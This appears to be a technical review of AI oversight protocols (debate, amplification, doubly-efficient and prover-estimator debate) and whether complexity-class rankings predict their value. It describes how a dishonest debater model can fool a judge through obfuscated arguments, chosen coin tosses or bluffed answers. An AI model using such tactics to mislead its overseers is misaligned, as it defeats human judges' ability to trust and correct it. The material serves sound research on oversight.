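In the simplest protocol to describe, the prover carries out the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. The prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which makes it infeasible to alter any entry later, and proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions. If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. The chance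 that the verifier misses all of them is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}$, or about 14%, and repeating the check reduces it. When ε is 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, however long the list is.

In the second setting, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and everyone may query it at any point of the finite field. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier uses a single query to check that the two match at a random point, which almost certainly reveals any mismatch between them.

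The table gives the four theorems without logarithmic factors. *D* is the depth of the computation, the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. Where σ appears, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most $2^{-\sigma}$.

| Assumption | Cheating prover's computing power | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | Unlimited | σ/ε | *D* |
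| Robust, with questions in *d* successive levels | Unlimited | σ*d*/ε | *dD* |
| Robust, with cryptography | Polynomial time | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Polynomial time | 1 | log *n* |

The low-degree result does little to weaken the case for a second debater when the oracle is a person, because it assumes that the oracle can answer at arbitrary field points. The traveller couldn't do that for hotel 37. The result suits a database better, because anyone with all the entries can extend them to a polynomial, but the verifier then needs a trustworthy source for the extended values.

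The robust result applies to human judges, and for robust questions it removes the need for an honest opponent. But many questions that matter for oversight aren't robust. In the contract example that Chen and colleagues start from, if every passage has to be acceptable, one wrong verdict can make a bad contract pass.

Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority. Suppose 11 people judge each of 1,000 passages. Six wrong verdicts out of 11,000 could still get one bad passage through, so the computation tolerates only five, a fraction ε of 1/2,200. The verifier then has to ask 4,400 questions, more than the 1,000 needed to ask one person about each passage. In a debate, one debater names the bad passage and the judge asks about that one. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how to formalise redundancy. Their protocols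 also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, which isn't available for tasks that people don't know how to do.

Guan and colleagues reduce the overhead for robust questions by rewinding the prover. The verifier saves the prover's state after the prover has worked out its list of answers, asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. As with the saved copies in cross-examination, no answer can depend on the other questions. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, unless the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind.

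The experiments tested the method on computations that query a small image classifier up to $2^{26}$ times, or about 67 million. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries. It ran faster than the full computation only when that computation made more than about seven million queries, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) offers another way to manage without an honest opponent when questions aren't robust. The oracle signs each answer, so a prover can show it to a verifier who never asked the question. Given a standard cryptographic assumption, a single prover can then convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation with oracle queries, including one that checks every passage of a contract. But the prover needs a signature for every answer, so a person has to judge every passage, and the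 method saves only the verifier's time. In a debate, or in a protocol that checks a sample, a model can fill in most of the verdicts by predicting them accurately.

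## Whether a larger class means better oversight

Suppose a laboratory must choose between debate and amplification, and knows only that debate reaches PSPACE and weak HCH reaches EXP. It needs four premises to conclude that it should choose amplification.

1. The judge carries out the chosen algorithm without error.
2. Training reaches optimal play.
3. The questions that matter lie outside the smaller class.
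4. The published bounds put the methods in the right order.

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* offers the ranking as a guide to how far beyond human ability each method could go, but doesn't go as far as giving this advice. There is a reasonable case for using the ranking as such a guide. A model that copies its judge can't become better than the judge, however large it grows. A method that reaches EXP doesn't have this limit, because its training signal still favours the right answer on questions that the judge could neither solve nor check. Researchers can also use proofs to compare two methods before anyone trains a model.

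One commenter defended the post by comparing it with work on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and reward. Some of those algorithms provably find the best policy given unlimited model capacity, computing power and data. The commenter trusted an algorithm more if it had such a proof, even though nobody has unlimited data. This is a good reason to want a proof that an oversight method works under ideal conditions. It is a weaker reason to rank the methods that have one by complexity class, because an algorithm either has a convergence proof or lacks it, so the comparison has no equivalent of a larger class.

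### A judge who makes no mistakes

Hubinger's judge can solve every problem in P, which no person can do. The commenter who defended the post noted that a person can work out whether a formula with fewer than ten clauses is satisfiable, although satisfiability in general is as hard as any problem in NP. The same person can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. P matches human ability poorly because a complexity class limits how fast the work may grow as questions get longer, whereas a person runs out of time or patience at some particular amount of work.

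Another commenter pointed out that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing how to solve it. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but nobody could have written it for more than three centuries. Hubinger's definition requires only that a suitable strategy for the judge exists, so a strategy that nobody could find would satisfy it.

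The published proofs improve on this by specifying the judge's rules. But the rules for amplification and market making start from a Turing machine that already solves the problem but takes too long to run. Someone asking whether a city should build a tram line has no such machine.

A judge who knows the rules may still apply them badly. Irving and colleagues listed ways to reduce the influence of prior beliefs and help people judge well enough for debate to work. Several people could vote on each debate. Overseers could ask judges what is known instead of what they believe, a change that has raised scores on science tests. Overseers could also learn which questions people judge badly and set those aside.

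Having judges vote reduces only some kinds of error. If each judge independently makes a mistake 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time. But if a shared prejudice makes each judge wrong 60% of the time on some question, a majority of five is wrong about 68% of the time. Optimal debaters would also learn to influence the judges' biases, which helps the honest side only if a bias is easier to reduce than to strengthen.

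People can sometimes follow a procedure without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about one small inference, such as whether "the free functor is unique" follows from three agreed statements about functors and adjoints. A judge who knows none of these words may still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't switch to another line, because she claimed this was the first mistake.

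Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether one debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. They also doubted that every good argument can be reduced to logical steps. Some reasoning uses concepts that nobody has formalised. Some may need methods that people don't yet have, just as a judge who had never learned about probability couldn't weigh several pieces of uncertain evidence. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the new method was sound, which might be impossible.

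### Equilibria that no machine can reach

The longest exchange below Hubinger's post was about optimal play. A critic set out an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. We can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate, HCH, market making and recursive reward modelling would solve problems outside P.
3. So we can't build machines that follow the equilibrium policies of these methods.
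4. Existing arguments that the methods are safe are about their equilibrium policies.
5. So if we trained real machines with these methods, the existing arguments would not establish that the machines were safe.

The post's defender replied that P was only an analogy for what humans can do. Under that reading, the argument would start from the claim that we can't build machines that solve problems humans can't solve, which is much less plausible. The critic took P literally, as the complexity class, and thought that AI might give only a polynomial speed-up over humans. The defender answered that if humans can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing else, then machines can't do anything that humans can't, so at least one of the two assumptions must be dropped.

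Someone else objected that an ordinary computer can run algorithms for problems provably outside P, although the algorithms take far too long on large inputs. The critic answered that "can" meant "can in practice".

Taken this way, the argument depends on the length of the questions. People ask questions of limited length, and a model might play perfectly on all of them, as a program easily could in debates about the primes below 1,024. The critic's conclusion would not apply to such a model. But the ranking would not help either, because any problem is in P once its questions have a maximum length, since a program could store all the answers in a table. Both the critic's argument and the preference for larger classes depend on the assumption that the difference between classes already matters at the lengths people care about.

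Hubinger broadly agreed with the critic's conclusion. He wrote that arguments about an equilibrium don't necessarily apply to real models, but that this isn't necessarily bad news for a method. Researchers would need guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

A larger class doesn't by itself make a method worse on the problems that a smaller class already contains. The critic suggested that reaching a very large class might even be a bad sign, which would reverse the ranking. The larger the class, the further its hardest problems are from anything a real model could solve, and the less we would learn from a proof about optimal models. But in Hubinger's definition the judge chooses a strategy for each problem separately. On an easy problem, the judge can use a strategy whose optimum is easy to learn, even if the method also reaches much harder problems.

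Behavior near the optimum is less clear. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would try to be honest, even if they sometimes missed an argument, but admitted that they had no solid argument for this. They treated whether training can find such play at all as a separate question.

In the prime-counting debate, a debater who plays close to optimally can still lose most of the time. Counting the primes below $2^{1000}$ takes 1,000 rounds, and if Alice's total is false, Bob has to dispute a false half in every round. Once he disputes a true half, Alice can defend it honestly to the end. If he chooses correctly in 99.9% of rounds on average, he catches the false total only about 37% of the time.

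Training could also move away from good play after finding it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, stop practising how to expose lies, and forget how. One of them then returns to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used such a pool, but later versions did well without one. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at the optimum.

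Go also gives the best reason not to demand optimal play. AlphaZero doesn't play Go perfectly, but it plays far better than any human. If someone asks for the best move, one copy of AlphaZero can propose it, another can try to refute it by playing on, and a novice can count the final score. The result is useful even though AlphaZero can't solve Go, let alone every problem in PSPACE. Useful oversight therefore doesn't require the assumption that training reaches optimal play, but without that assumption the complexity class no longer describes what the trained model can do.

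### Whether the important questions are that hard

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that an AI system can be superhuman without solving anything outside P. In the commenter's example, nobody has a good method for estimating the aerodynamic efficiency of a new wind turbine until an AI system devises one. The calculation may always have been feasible, and people just hadn't written the program yet.

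People would still need oversight to decide whether to trust the turbine estimate. But Hubinger's ranking treats this case as already solved, because it assumes a judge that can solve every problem in P, and a model that imitates this judge would get the estimate right. Much of the gap between what people and AI systems can do may lie inside P, where all the methods on the list rank equally.

Complexity classes also describe the hardest questions of each length and require exact answers. A delivery company needs only a good route for tomorrow's parcels, even if it is 1% longer than the shortest. A problem such as finding the shortest route can lie outside P, if P differs from NP, even though a program can quickly find good approximate answers for the cases that come up in practice.

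The lower classes are more likely to matter at human scale, because they differ in the structure of their questions as well as in difficulty. A person can answer some questions alone. For others, the person needs to see a good argument, and for others still, both the argument and the best objection to it. "Is there a plan for this hospital with no serious flaw?" is of the last kind, and has the same $\exists x \, \forall y$ form as the holiday debate. A judge who could assess any one plan against any one criticism might still never think of the right criticism, which would be a reason to add a second model even if the hospital had only 50 possible plans. It is harder to find an everyday counterpart to the difference between EXP and R.

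Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that methods from interactive proofs suit only mathematically precise problems, where a verifier can efficiently check the exact point of disagreement. Debate is further limited because it needs a human whose answers are correct and unbiased. The objection is strongest for questions that depend on taste or loosely defined values, and weaker for a question such as whether a bridge will hold, which may have a definite answer even though people state it in ordinary words. Still, it implies that we can learn nothing from a problem's complexity class until someone has defined exactly what counts as a correct answer.

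Even a large class leaves some questions out, and it matters how a method fails on them. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to admit ignorance and win by justifying it. Suppose a debate about a game may last only 100 moves. Alice can claim that the game will take too long to settle. The two then play, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to delay. If Bob succeeds, he has shown that Alice was wrong. Otherwise, she has shown that the outcome depends on longer games.

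This rule needs a careful balance. If a debater can always win by saying that nobody can be certain of anything, the debates are useless, but overseers would notice. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice should admit ignorance but Bob can't show that she should. Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance acceptable but thought successful lies could be disastrous. Two methods that reach the same class could differ completely on this point, because the class depends only on the problems a method gets right.

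### The order of the list

Because most of the placements are only lower bounds, the list is a poor way to choose between proposals. A laboratory that followed it would have had no preference between debate and amplification on 16 July 2020 but would have preferred amplification six days later, although neither method had changed.

### The best of a thousand holidays

In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, a debate finds the best of 1,000 destinations in two moves, because Bob can name any rival that beats Alice's choice. Amplification needs about ten levels, because the person must keep splitting the list in half. If the options were all the itineraries that 100 yes-or-no choices can describe, amplification would need 100 levels and debate would still need two moves.

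The ranking does not predict how debate and amplification differ when the task is to find the best of 1,000 listed destinations. This takes only 999 comparisons, so the problem is in P, which every ranked method reaches. Where the ranking separates the two methods, it puts amplification first. The difference comes from who looks for a rival destination. In debate, Bob's reward leads him to search the whole list, whereas a person using amplification has to divide the list into questions.

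The result also depends on the judge making no mistakes. Suppose the judge gets 1% of pairs the wrong way round, at random, and always gives the same verdict on the same pair. The judge will then wrongly prefer about ten of the best destination's 999 rivals, and Bob only has to name one of them. The best destination survives every possible challenge with probability $0.99^{999}$, or about one in 23,000. The other destinations do no better, so Alice will almost always lose whatever she says, and her training gives her no reason to name the best one.

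In amplification, the best destination has to win about ten comparisons, and how the person splits the list determines which ones. If the judge is right 99% of the time, it wins all of them with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. That accuracy is therefore good enough for ten levels of amplification, but not for a two-move debate.

| | Two-move debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Published class of the full method | PSPACE | EXP (lower bound) |
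| Depth for 1,000 destinations | 2 moves | About 10 levels |
| Chance that the best one survives, with no judging errors | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that the best one survives, with 1% of pairs misjudged | About 0.004% | About 90% |

Longer debates can repair some of this damage. In Irving and colleagues' version, the judge prefers Bali until Alice mentions the passport. If Alice is honest and can correct each of the judge's mistakes with another statement, Bob gains nothing by looking for them. But this requires more than two moves and a judge who changes their mind for good reasons. Neither depth nor class is enough to predict which method will work better with a judge who makes mistakes.

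### Simulations that involve chance

The halving debate fails when a simulation's steps involve chance, because a dishonest debater can choose the random events. So it may not settle what a simulation of the weather or an economy predicts, even though PSPACE includes long simulations whose state stays small.

A counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, depending on a coin toss. After 1,000 steps it will usually be within about 60 of where it started. Alice claims that a typical run ends at 200. Ending at 200 would take 600 heads, and the chance of getting at least that many is about one in seven billion.

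The judge asks Alice where the counter was after 500 steps, and she says 100. Bob can dispute either half of the run, but both halves are possible. After about ten rounds, they have narrowed the dispute to one step, in which the counter moves from 57 to 58. Alice chose all the coin tosses to suit her answer, but each one looks ordinary, so the judge confirms that a coin toss can do this and Alice wins.

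Bob does have a good objection in this case, because the counter rose by 100 in each half of the run, when the ups and downs should mostly have cancelled out. Irving and colleagues thought an honest debater could sometimes find a quantity like this that changes implausibly, but they did not believe one always exists. In a weather simulation, for example, a few well-chosen disturbances might steer a storm towards a city without making any single measurement look odd.

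Bob could also present a run of his own in which the storm misses the city. This would show that one run isn't enough to decide whether to evacuate. But a dishonest Bob could do the same when Alice's run is typical and his is rare. The judge sees two runs made of plausible steps and can't tell which is rare.

The theorem still holds if the question specifies the random events in advance, for instance by including a seed, a short number from which a program generates them all. If the people running the debate choose the seed at random, Alice cannot choose the coin tosses.

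But the debaters now need an exact account of the run with that seed. A model might contain a great deal of information about storms and still be unable to predict this run without carrying out every step, especially if the system is chaotic and tiny differences grow quickly. Irving and colleagues therefore doubted that real models could learn to play this game.

Statistical questions are awkward for debate even without chance. To settle the average income of eight million people, the debaters would split them into halves, state the average of each half, and repeat this with a disputed half for about 23 rounds, until they disputed one person's income. The judge needs a clear way to refer to each group, and the debaters need to know its average. "People whose record number begins with 0110" is clear, but even someone who knows the country's economy well would have no idea what that group earns.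 Debate avoided the ten levels that amplification needed in the holiday example, but it can't avoid such levels here.

All of these problems are in PSPACE, and debate's complexity class is the same whether or not the natural protocol works. A laboratory trying to oversee economic forecasts would learn more from the coin-toss example than from the theorem.

### Counting messages instead of classes

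Nayebi proposes a different measure, the number of messages that people and AI systems need to exchange before they agree. In this framework, each side starts with its own beliefs about a task and its own partial information. They exchange messages until their estimates of some quantity, such as how good an outcome is, differ by at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. For two fully rational agents and one task with *D* possible states, the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

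$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

A task described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible states, and each further feature doubles the number. Nayebi concludes that agreement can be infeasible in practice even when both sides are rational and want to cooperate. Limited computing power and noisy messages make the overhead of reaching agreement exponentially worse. Nayebi also proves a lower bound showing that no protocol can avoid this overhead when the number of tasks or agents is exponential.

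Nayebi treats debate as a special case in which the two debaters must agree exactly. In the game Irving and colleagues describe, however, the debaters may disagree to the end, and the judge picks a winner. Nayebi also says the 2018 version of debate takes exponentially many messages, but the theorem for that version needs only polynomially many. The debaters' computation may be exponential, but the judge doesn't see that computation.

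The two results therefore don't conflict. The debate theorem assumes that both debaters already know everything relevant and that the question has a definite answer. Nayebi measures how much work it takes for agents who start with different beliefs to reach agreement. If people and AI systems first have to work out what the people want, that work comes before any debate, and no complexity class on Hubinger's list includes it.

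### Three readings of the ranking

The critic and the defender of Hubinger's post disagreed partly because they read it differently. The critic took it literally, having searched for the word "analog" and not found it outside the comments. The defender took the proofs as illustrations of how each method is supposed to outperform a human. Hubinger replied that he had made whatever assumptions the proofs needed, and that he thought it reasonable to read the proofs as something like analogies that give a sense of how powerful each method is in theory. These answers suggest three possible readings, each open to different objections.

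| Reading | What "debate reaches PSPACE" would mean | Objections that defeat or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal forecast | Trained debaters will answer every question in PSPACE | Physical machines can't do this; people can't carry out every polynomial-time algorithm |
| Limit set by supervision | A perfect learner with a perfect judge could get as far as PSPACE | Human judges make mistakes; most of the other placements are only lower bounds |
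| Illustration of a mechanism | Narrowing a disagreement lets a weak judge settle a large question | The proof may rely on steps that nobody would use in practice |

The literal forecast is false, though if it were true it would support choosing the method with the larger class. Irving and colleagues had already rejected it for debate, and nobody in the 2020 exchange defended it.

The critic's argument about physical machines doesn't refute the claim about supervision, which already assumes a perfect learner, but it makes the claim less useful for choosing between the stronger methods. If no real model can solve all of PSPACE, a training signal that would support EXP wouldn't help the laboratory's models on the hardest questions. The limit set by supervision matters more at the bottom of the list. Imitation can't take a model beyond its judge, so a laboratory that wants to go further has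 good reason to look for another method. An error-prone judge is a more serious problem for the claim than physical limits are, because the judge's verdicts are part of the supervision.

If we read a proof as an illustration, it is useful to the extent that its steps resemble what people and models would really do. The 2018 debate proof narrows a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also why one might expect honesty to win in a real debate. The defender found Hubinger's proofs less convincing because they have the judge simulate a Turing machine, which the defender did not expect to happen in practice with any of the methods.

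Hubinger used Turing machines because he wasn't confident in his understanding of the standard hardest problems in PSPACE and EXP, so a different proof can illustrate the same method better. Irving and colleagues' comparison between amplification and recursion is closer to real use, because people do sometimes settle a question by considering two cases and combining the answers. But that comparison takes amplification only to PSPACE. In Hubinger's proof for EXP, the judge asks what symbol was in a given cell at a given step, which is unlike any question a person would ask an assistant when checking a contract. A laboratory that preferred amplification to debate because amplification reaches a higher class would be relying on this part of the proof.

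## What honest debaters can afford to compute

The complexity class of an oversight method doesn't measure how much work an honest model has to do. In the halving debate about a run of $2^{100}$ steps, the judge checks a single step, but Alice has to know what the program's memory contained halfway through. In general, she can learn this only by running the program, so defending a true claim may take her about $10^{30}$ steps. This is the long computation problem. The PSPACE theorem avoids it by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

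Nobody expected real debaters to have that power. The hope was that a model would learn shortcuts to answers whose full justification, in steps people understand, would be exponentially long, and that debate would let the judge check a few well-chosen parts of that justification. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* called this hope overly optimistic. In their experiments, a dishonest debater could often win even though the honest one already knew the right answer.

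### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Fast tests show that the number has factors without revealing any of them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. But if he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows a feasible way to find one.

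They also use formal logic to show how Alice can defend a false statement *F*. She picks a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, her second claim is false. If *A* is false, her first claim is false and her second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So exactly one claim is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. Alice can defend each claim in the same way, using a new fifty-fifty statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false.

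If Bob has to guess at each of the ten halvings, he reaches the false claim with probability $1/2^{10}$, or once in 1,024 debates on average. Otherwise, Alice ends up defending a true claim and wins. If *F* had been true and she had argued for it honestly, she would have won every time. Honesty is still the best strategy, but it raises her win rate only from about 99.9% to 100%. If the judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong at random, the two rates become about 98.9% and 99.0%. Training could easily miss such a small difference.

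Bob can tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long true argument, and in both cases almost any step the judge checks will be correct. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might not be fooled by the RSA example, since Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. They were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying.

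Their honest physics arguments were also long. Two already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The final disagreements were often so slight that the judge would have needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater.

A reader suggested that Bob should start a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that Bob's reasons for thinking so may be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy, but be unable to prove it to a judge without that experience.

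Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust arguments short enough to search for a single flaw and arguments robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws. They found that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a complexity class like NP except that the program checking the proof may toss coins and has a small chance of error. Debate with such debaters therefore drops from PSPACE to roughly the level of direct judging.

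Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and nobody can tell this tree of questions from a good one without expanding the whole tree. Amplification's placement at EXP doesn't account for this, because it assumes an optimal model.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to make a debater write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this approach in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate (ICML 2024). They require that the honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and that the judge does much less work than either debater.

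Human judgement is again an oracle. When a debater queries it, the model predicts what a person would say, but when the judge queries it, a person answers. Only the judge's queries take human time, so the debaters can make as many predictions as the computation needs.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of a computation, including her predictions of human verdicts. Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, which requires asking a person at most one question. For a contract with 1,000 passages, Alice predicts 1,000 verdicts and a person gives at most one. Bob can find a mistake by doing the computation himself, because no part of it depends on a claim that neither debater can check.

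The table lists the main theorems. *T* is the number of steps in the computation, *S* is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of a question to a person. *O*(…) means "at most proportional to", and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to people's answers.

| Setting | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human answers, debate by halving | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
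| Fixed human answers, whole computation written out | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Human answers that vary | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+l\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |
| Fixed answers, and Alice first proposes a solution to check | $O(T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Varying answers, and Alice first proposes a solution to check | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+l\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

In the last two rows, the honest debater's work doesn't include finding the solution. The first row also shows how much computation the honest debater may need in the 2018 result. A problem in PSPACE can have an exponential *T* with a polynomial *S*, in which case the judge's work stays polynomial but the honest debater's becomes exponential.

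### A debate about uncertain judgements

People often answer the same question differently, so the protocol for this case works with probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw, and people may disagree about what counts as a clear flaw.

1. Alice states the probability that the next step gives a 1 rather than a 0. For a question to a person, this is the chance that a person would say yes. For an ordinary calculation, it is 0 or 1.
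2. Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1. Each choice comes from a separate copy of the debater, so neither can adjust to the other.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the step gives a 1. Otherwise it gives a 0.
4. If Bob thinks that Alice's probability is wrong, he can stop the debate. The judge then puts that question to many people and compares their answers with her figure. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and Bob wins if they aren't.
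5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step gives the answer.

Suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in some study. If Bob objects and about 75% of the people asked do find one, Alice wins.

The sum in step 3 is random as long as one debater chooses at random, so a dishonest debater can't control it. This prevents the trick with the coin-toss counter, where Alice chose all the tosses to suit her answer. But the debaters have to go through all 1,000 tosses in order, instead of settling the dispute by halving it ten times.

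If the probabilities of people's answers change by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most *K* times that amount. Suppose everyone approves each of a contract's 1,000 passages. If the approval rate for each passage fell to 99.9%, the chance that all of them pass would fall to about 37%, so *K* is about 1,000. The number of questions people must answer grows with $K^2$, which is about a million here, while asking about every passage would take only 1,000. The theorem reduces human effort only when *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

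A constant number of questions can still be very large. With the constants in the paper, the judge asks about 20 million questions when *K* is 1, because the proof compares Alice's figure with people's answers to within 1/600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using different constants. The result shows how the amount of work grows, but a practical version would need a much smaller sample.

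Doubly-efficient debate covers problems whose answers a person could check by reading a polynomially long record of the reasoning, given enough time. It doesn't cover all of PSPACE, which includes problems whose only known records are exponentially long. It would rank no higher than direct judging in Hubinger's ranking, because his judge can already check any polynomially long record. The ranking doesn't count it as an improvement if the judge reads one passage instead of 1,000.

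### When the full argument is too long

A record can have polynomial length and still be too long to write. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that answers a question in a thousand steps, while the version people can follow takes a million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to doubly-efficient debate, represents this difference with two oracles, one for human judgement and one for what the model can work out from its learned shortcuts. Either may answer yes, no or "I don't know". The model's oracle matches every yes or no from the human oracle and may answer more questions, and each of its answers can be expanded into steps that people can judge.

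Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes the short version, Bob picks one step, and Alice expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But Alice can bluff by writing a definite yes or no where her oracle would return "I don't know". If one of her answers is wrong and Bob's oracle also returns "I don't know" for it, Bob has to check all of them and the saving is lost.

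The follow-up considers letting Bob test whether Alice is bluffing with a problem he prepared himself. If Alice claims to know that a large number has no factors in some range, Bob can multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the result. If the copy answers wrongly, Bob reveals the primes and shows that Alice can't solve problems of this kind. This works only if Bob can make problems with known solutions and the copy can't tell them from the real one.

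Bob can't always prepare a problem whose solution he already knows. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any text into a number that looks random. If the problem is to find a text whose number meets a fixed, rare condition, Bob can't prepare an example, because finding even one solution is hard for him too. He can prepare one if the target can be any number, by choosing a text first and using its number as the target. A reader also asked why the copy of Alice wouldn't just say "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if Bob's problem were known to be about as hard as the original, and nobody had found a useful way to state that assumption.

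### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
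2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's new probabilities shows what they imply for the current claim. If they differ from his earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains on average at Bob's expense. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
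5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that one.
6. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

In Alice's argument with 1,024 claims, Bob knows that *F* is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He doesn't know which half of the argument contains the false claim, so he gives each half a 50% chance of being false. He gives each quarter a 25% chance, and so on down to $1/1{,}024$ for a single claim. Alice can then bet that he is too pessimistic about the claim she has reached. She gains $1/1{,}024$ if it is true, which happens 1,023 times in 1,024, and loses $1{,}023/1{,}024$ if it is false, so her average gain is zero. She won almost every debate with the same argument when each halving required a guess.

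Bob could also treat a true argument this way, by pretending that one of its 1,024 claims is false. An honest Alice would win the final bet every time but gain only $1/1{,}024$. Honesty would again have a very small advantage, because the argument fails if any one of its claims is false.

The method therefore works best with arguments that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting a claim *ρ*-stable if it meets the following condition. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then the answer to the main claim has at most a probability ρε of changing, however the errors are related. Suppose a claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a claim needs all *q* of its subclaims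 to be true, ρ is *q*. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors corrected this, and the definition here comes from the revision of July 2026.)

Suppose an argument has *d* levels. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and each split is stable, honesty earns her an average of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

whatever Bob does, except on a small share of questions. If Alice uses any other strategy, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

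$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

The second guarantee doesn't require stability. An unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest Alice win. The method may therefore be useless for some questions, but it doesn't reward false answers to them.

Bob can make η smaller by doing more work. His cost is at most proportional to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

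counting each consultation of Alice's model as one operation, where *n* is the length of the question. The factor $2^{3q}$ comes from giving a probability to every combination of answers. It is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to use small splits. To tell truth from lies, η also has to be smaller than $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which makes Bob's cost grow as $\rho^{2(d+1)}$. By this bound, the method costs less than checking all $q^d$ pieces of a deep argument only if ρ is less than about the square root of *q*.

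The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find him. It starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely, and corrects him whenever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth. He needs few corrections, so the finished Bob is feasible to run. But the corrections require the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute, so real training would have to find him some other way.

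Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about training in which Alice fixes her strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can. At the resulting equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if the conditions on her knowledge and on stability each fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. For 95% accuracy with ten levels and a ρ of 2, each condition can fail on at most about one question in 205,000.

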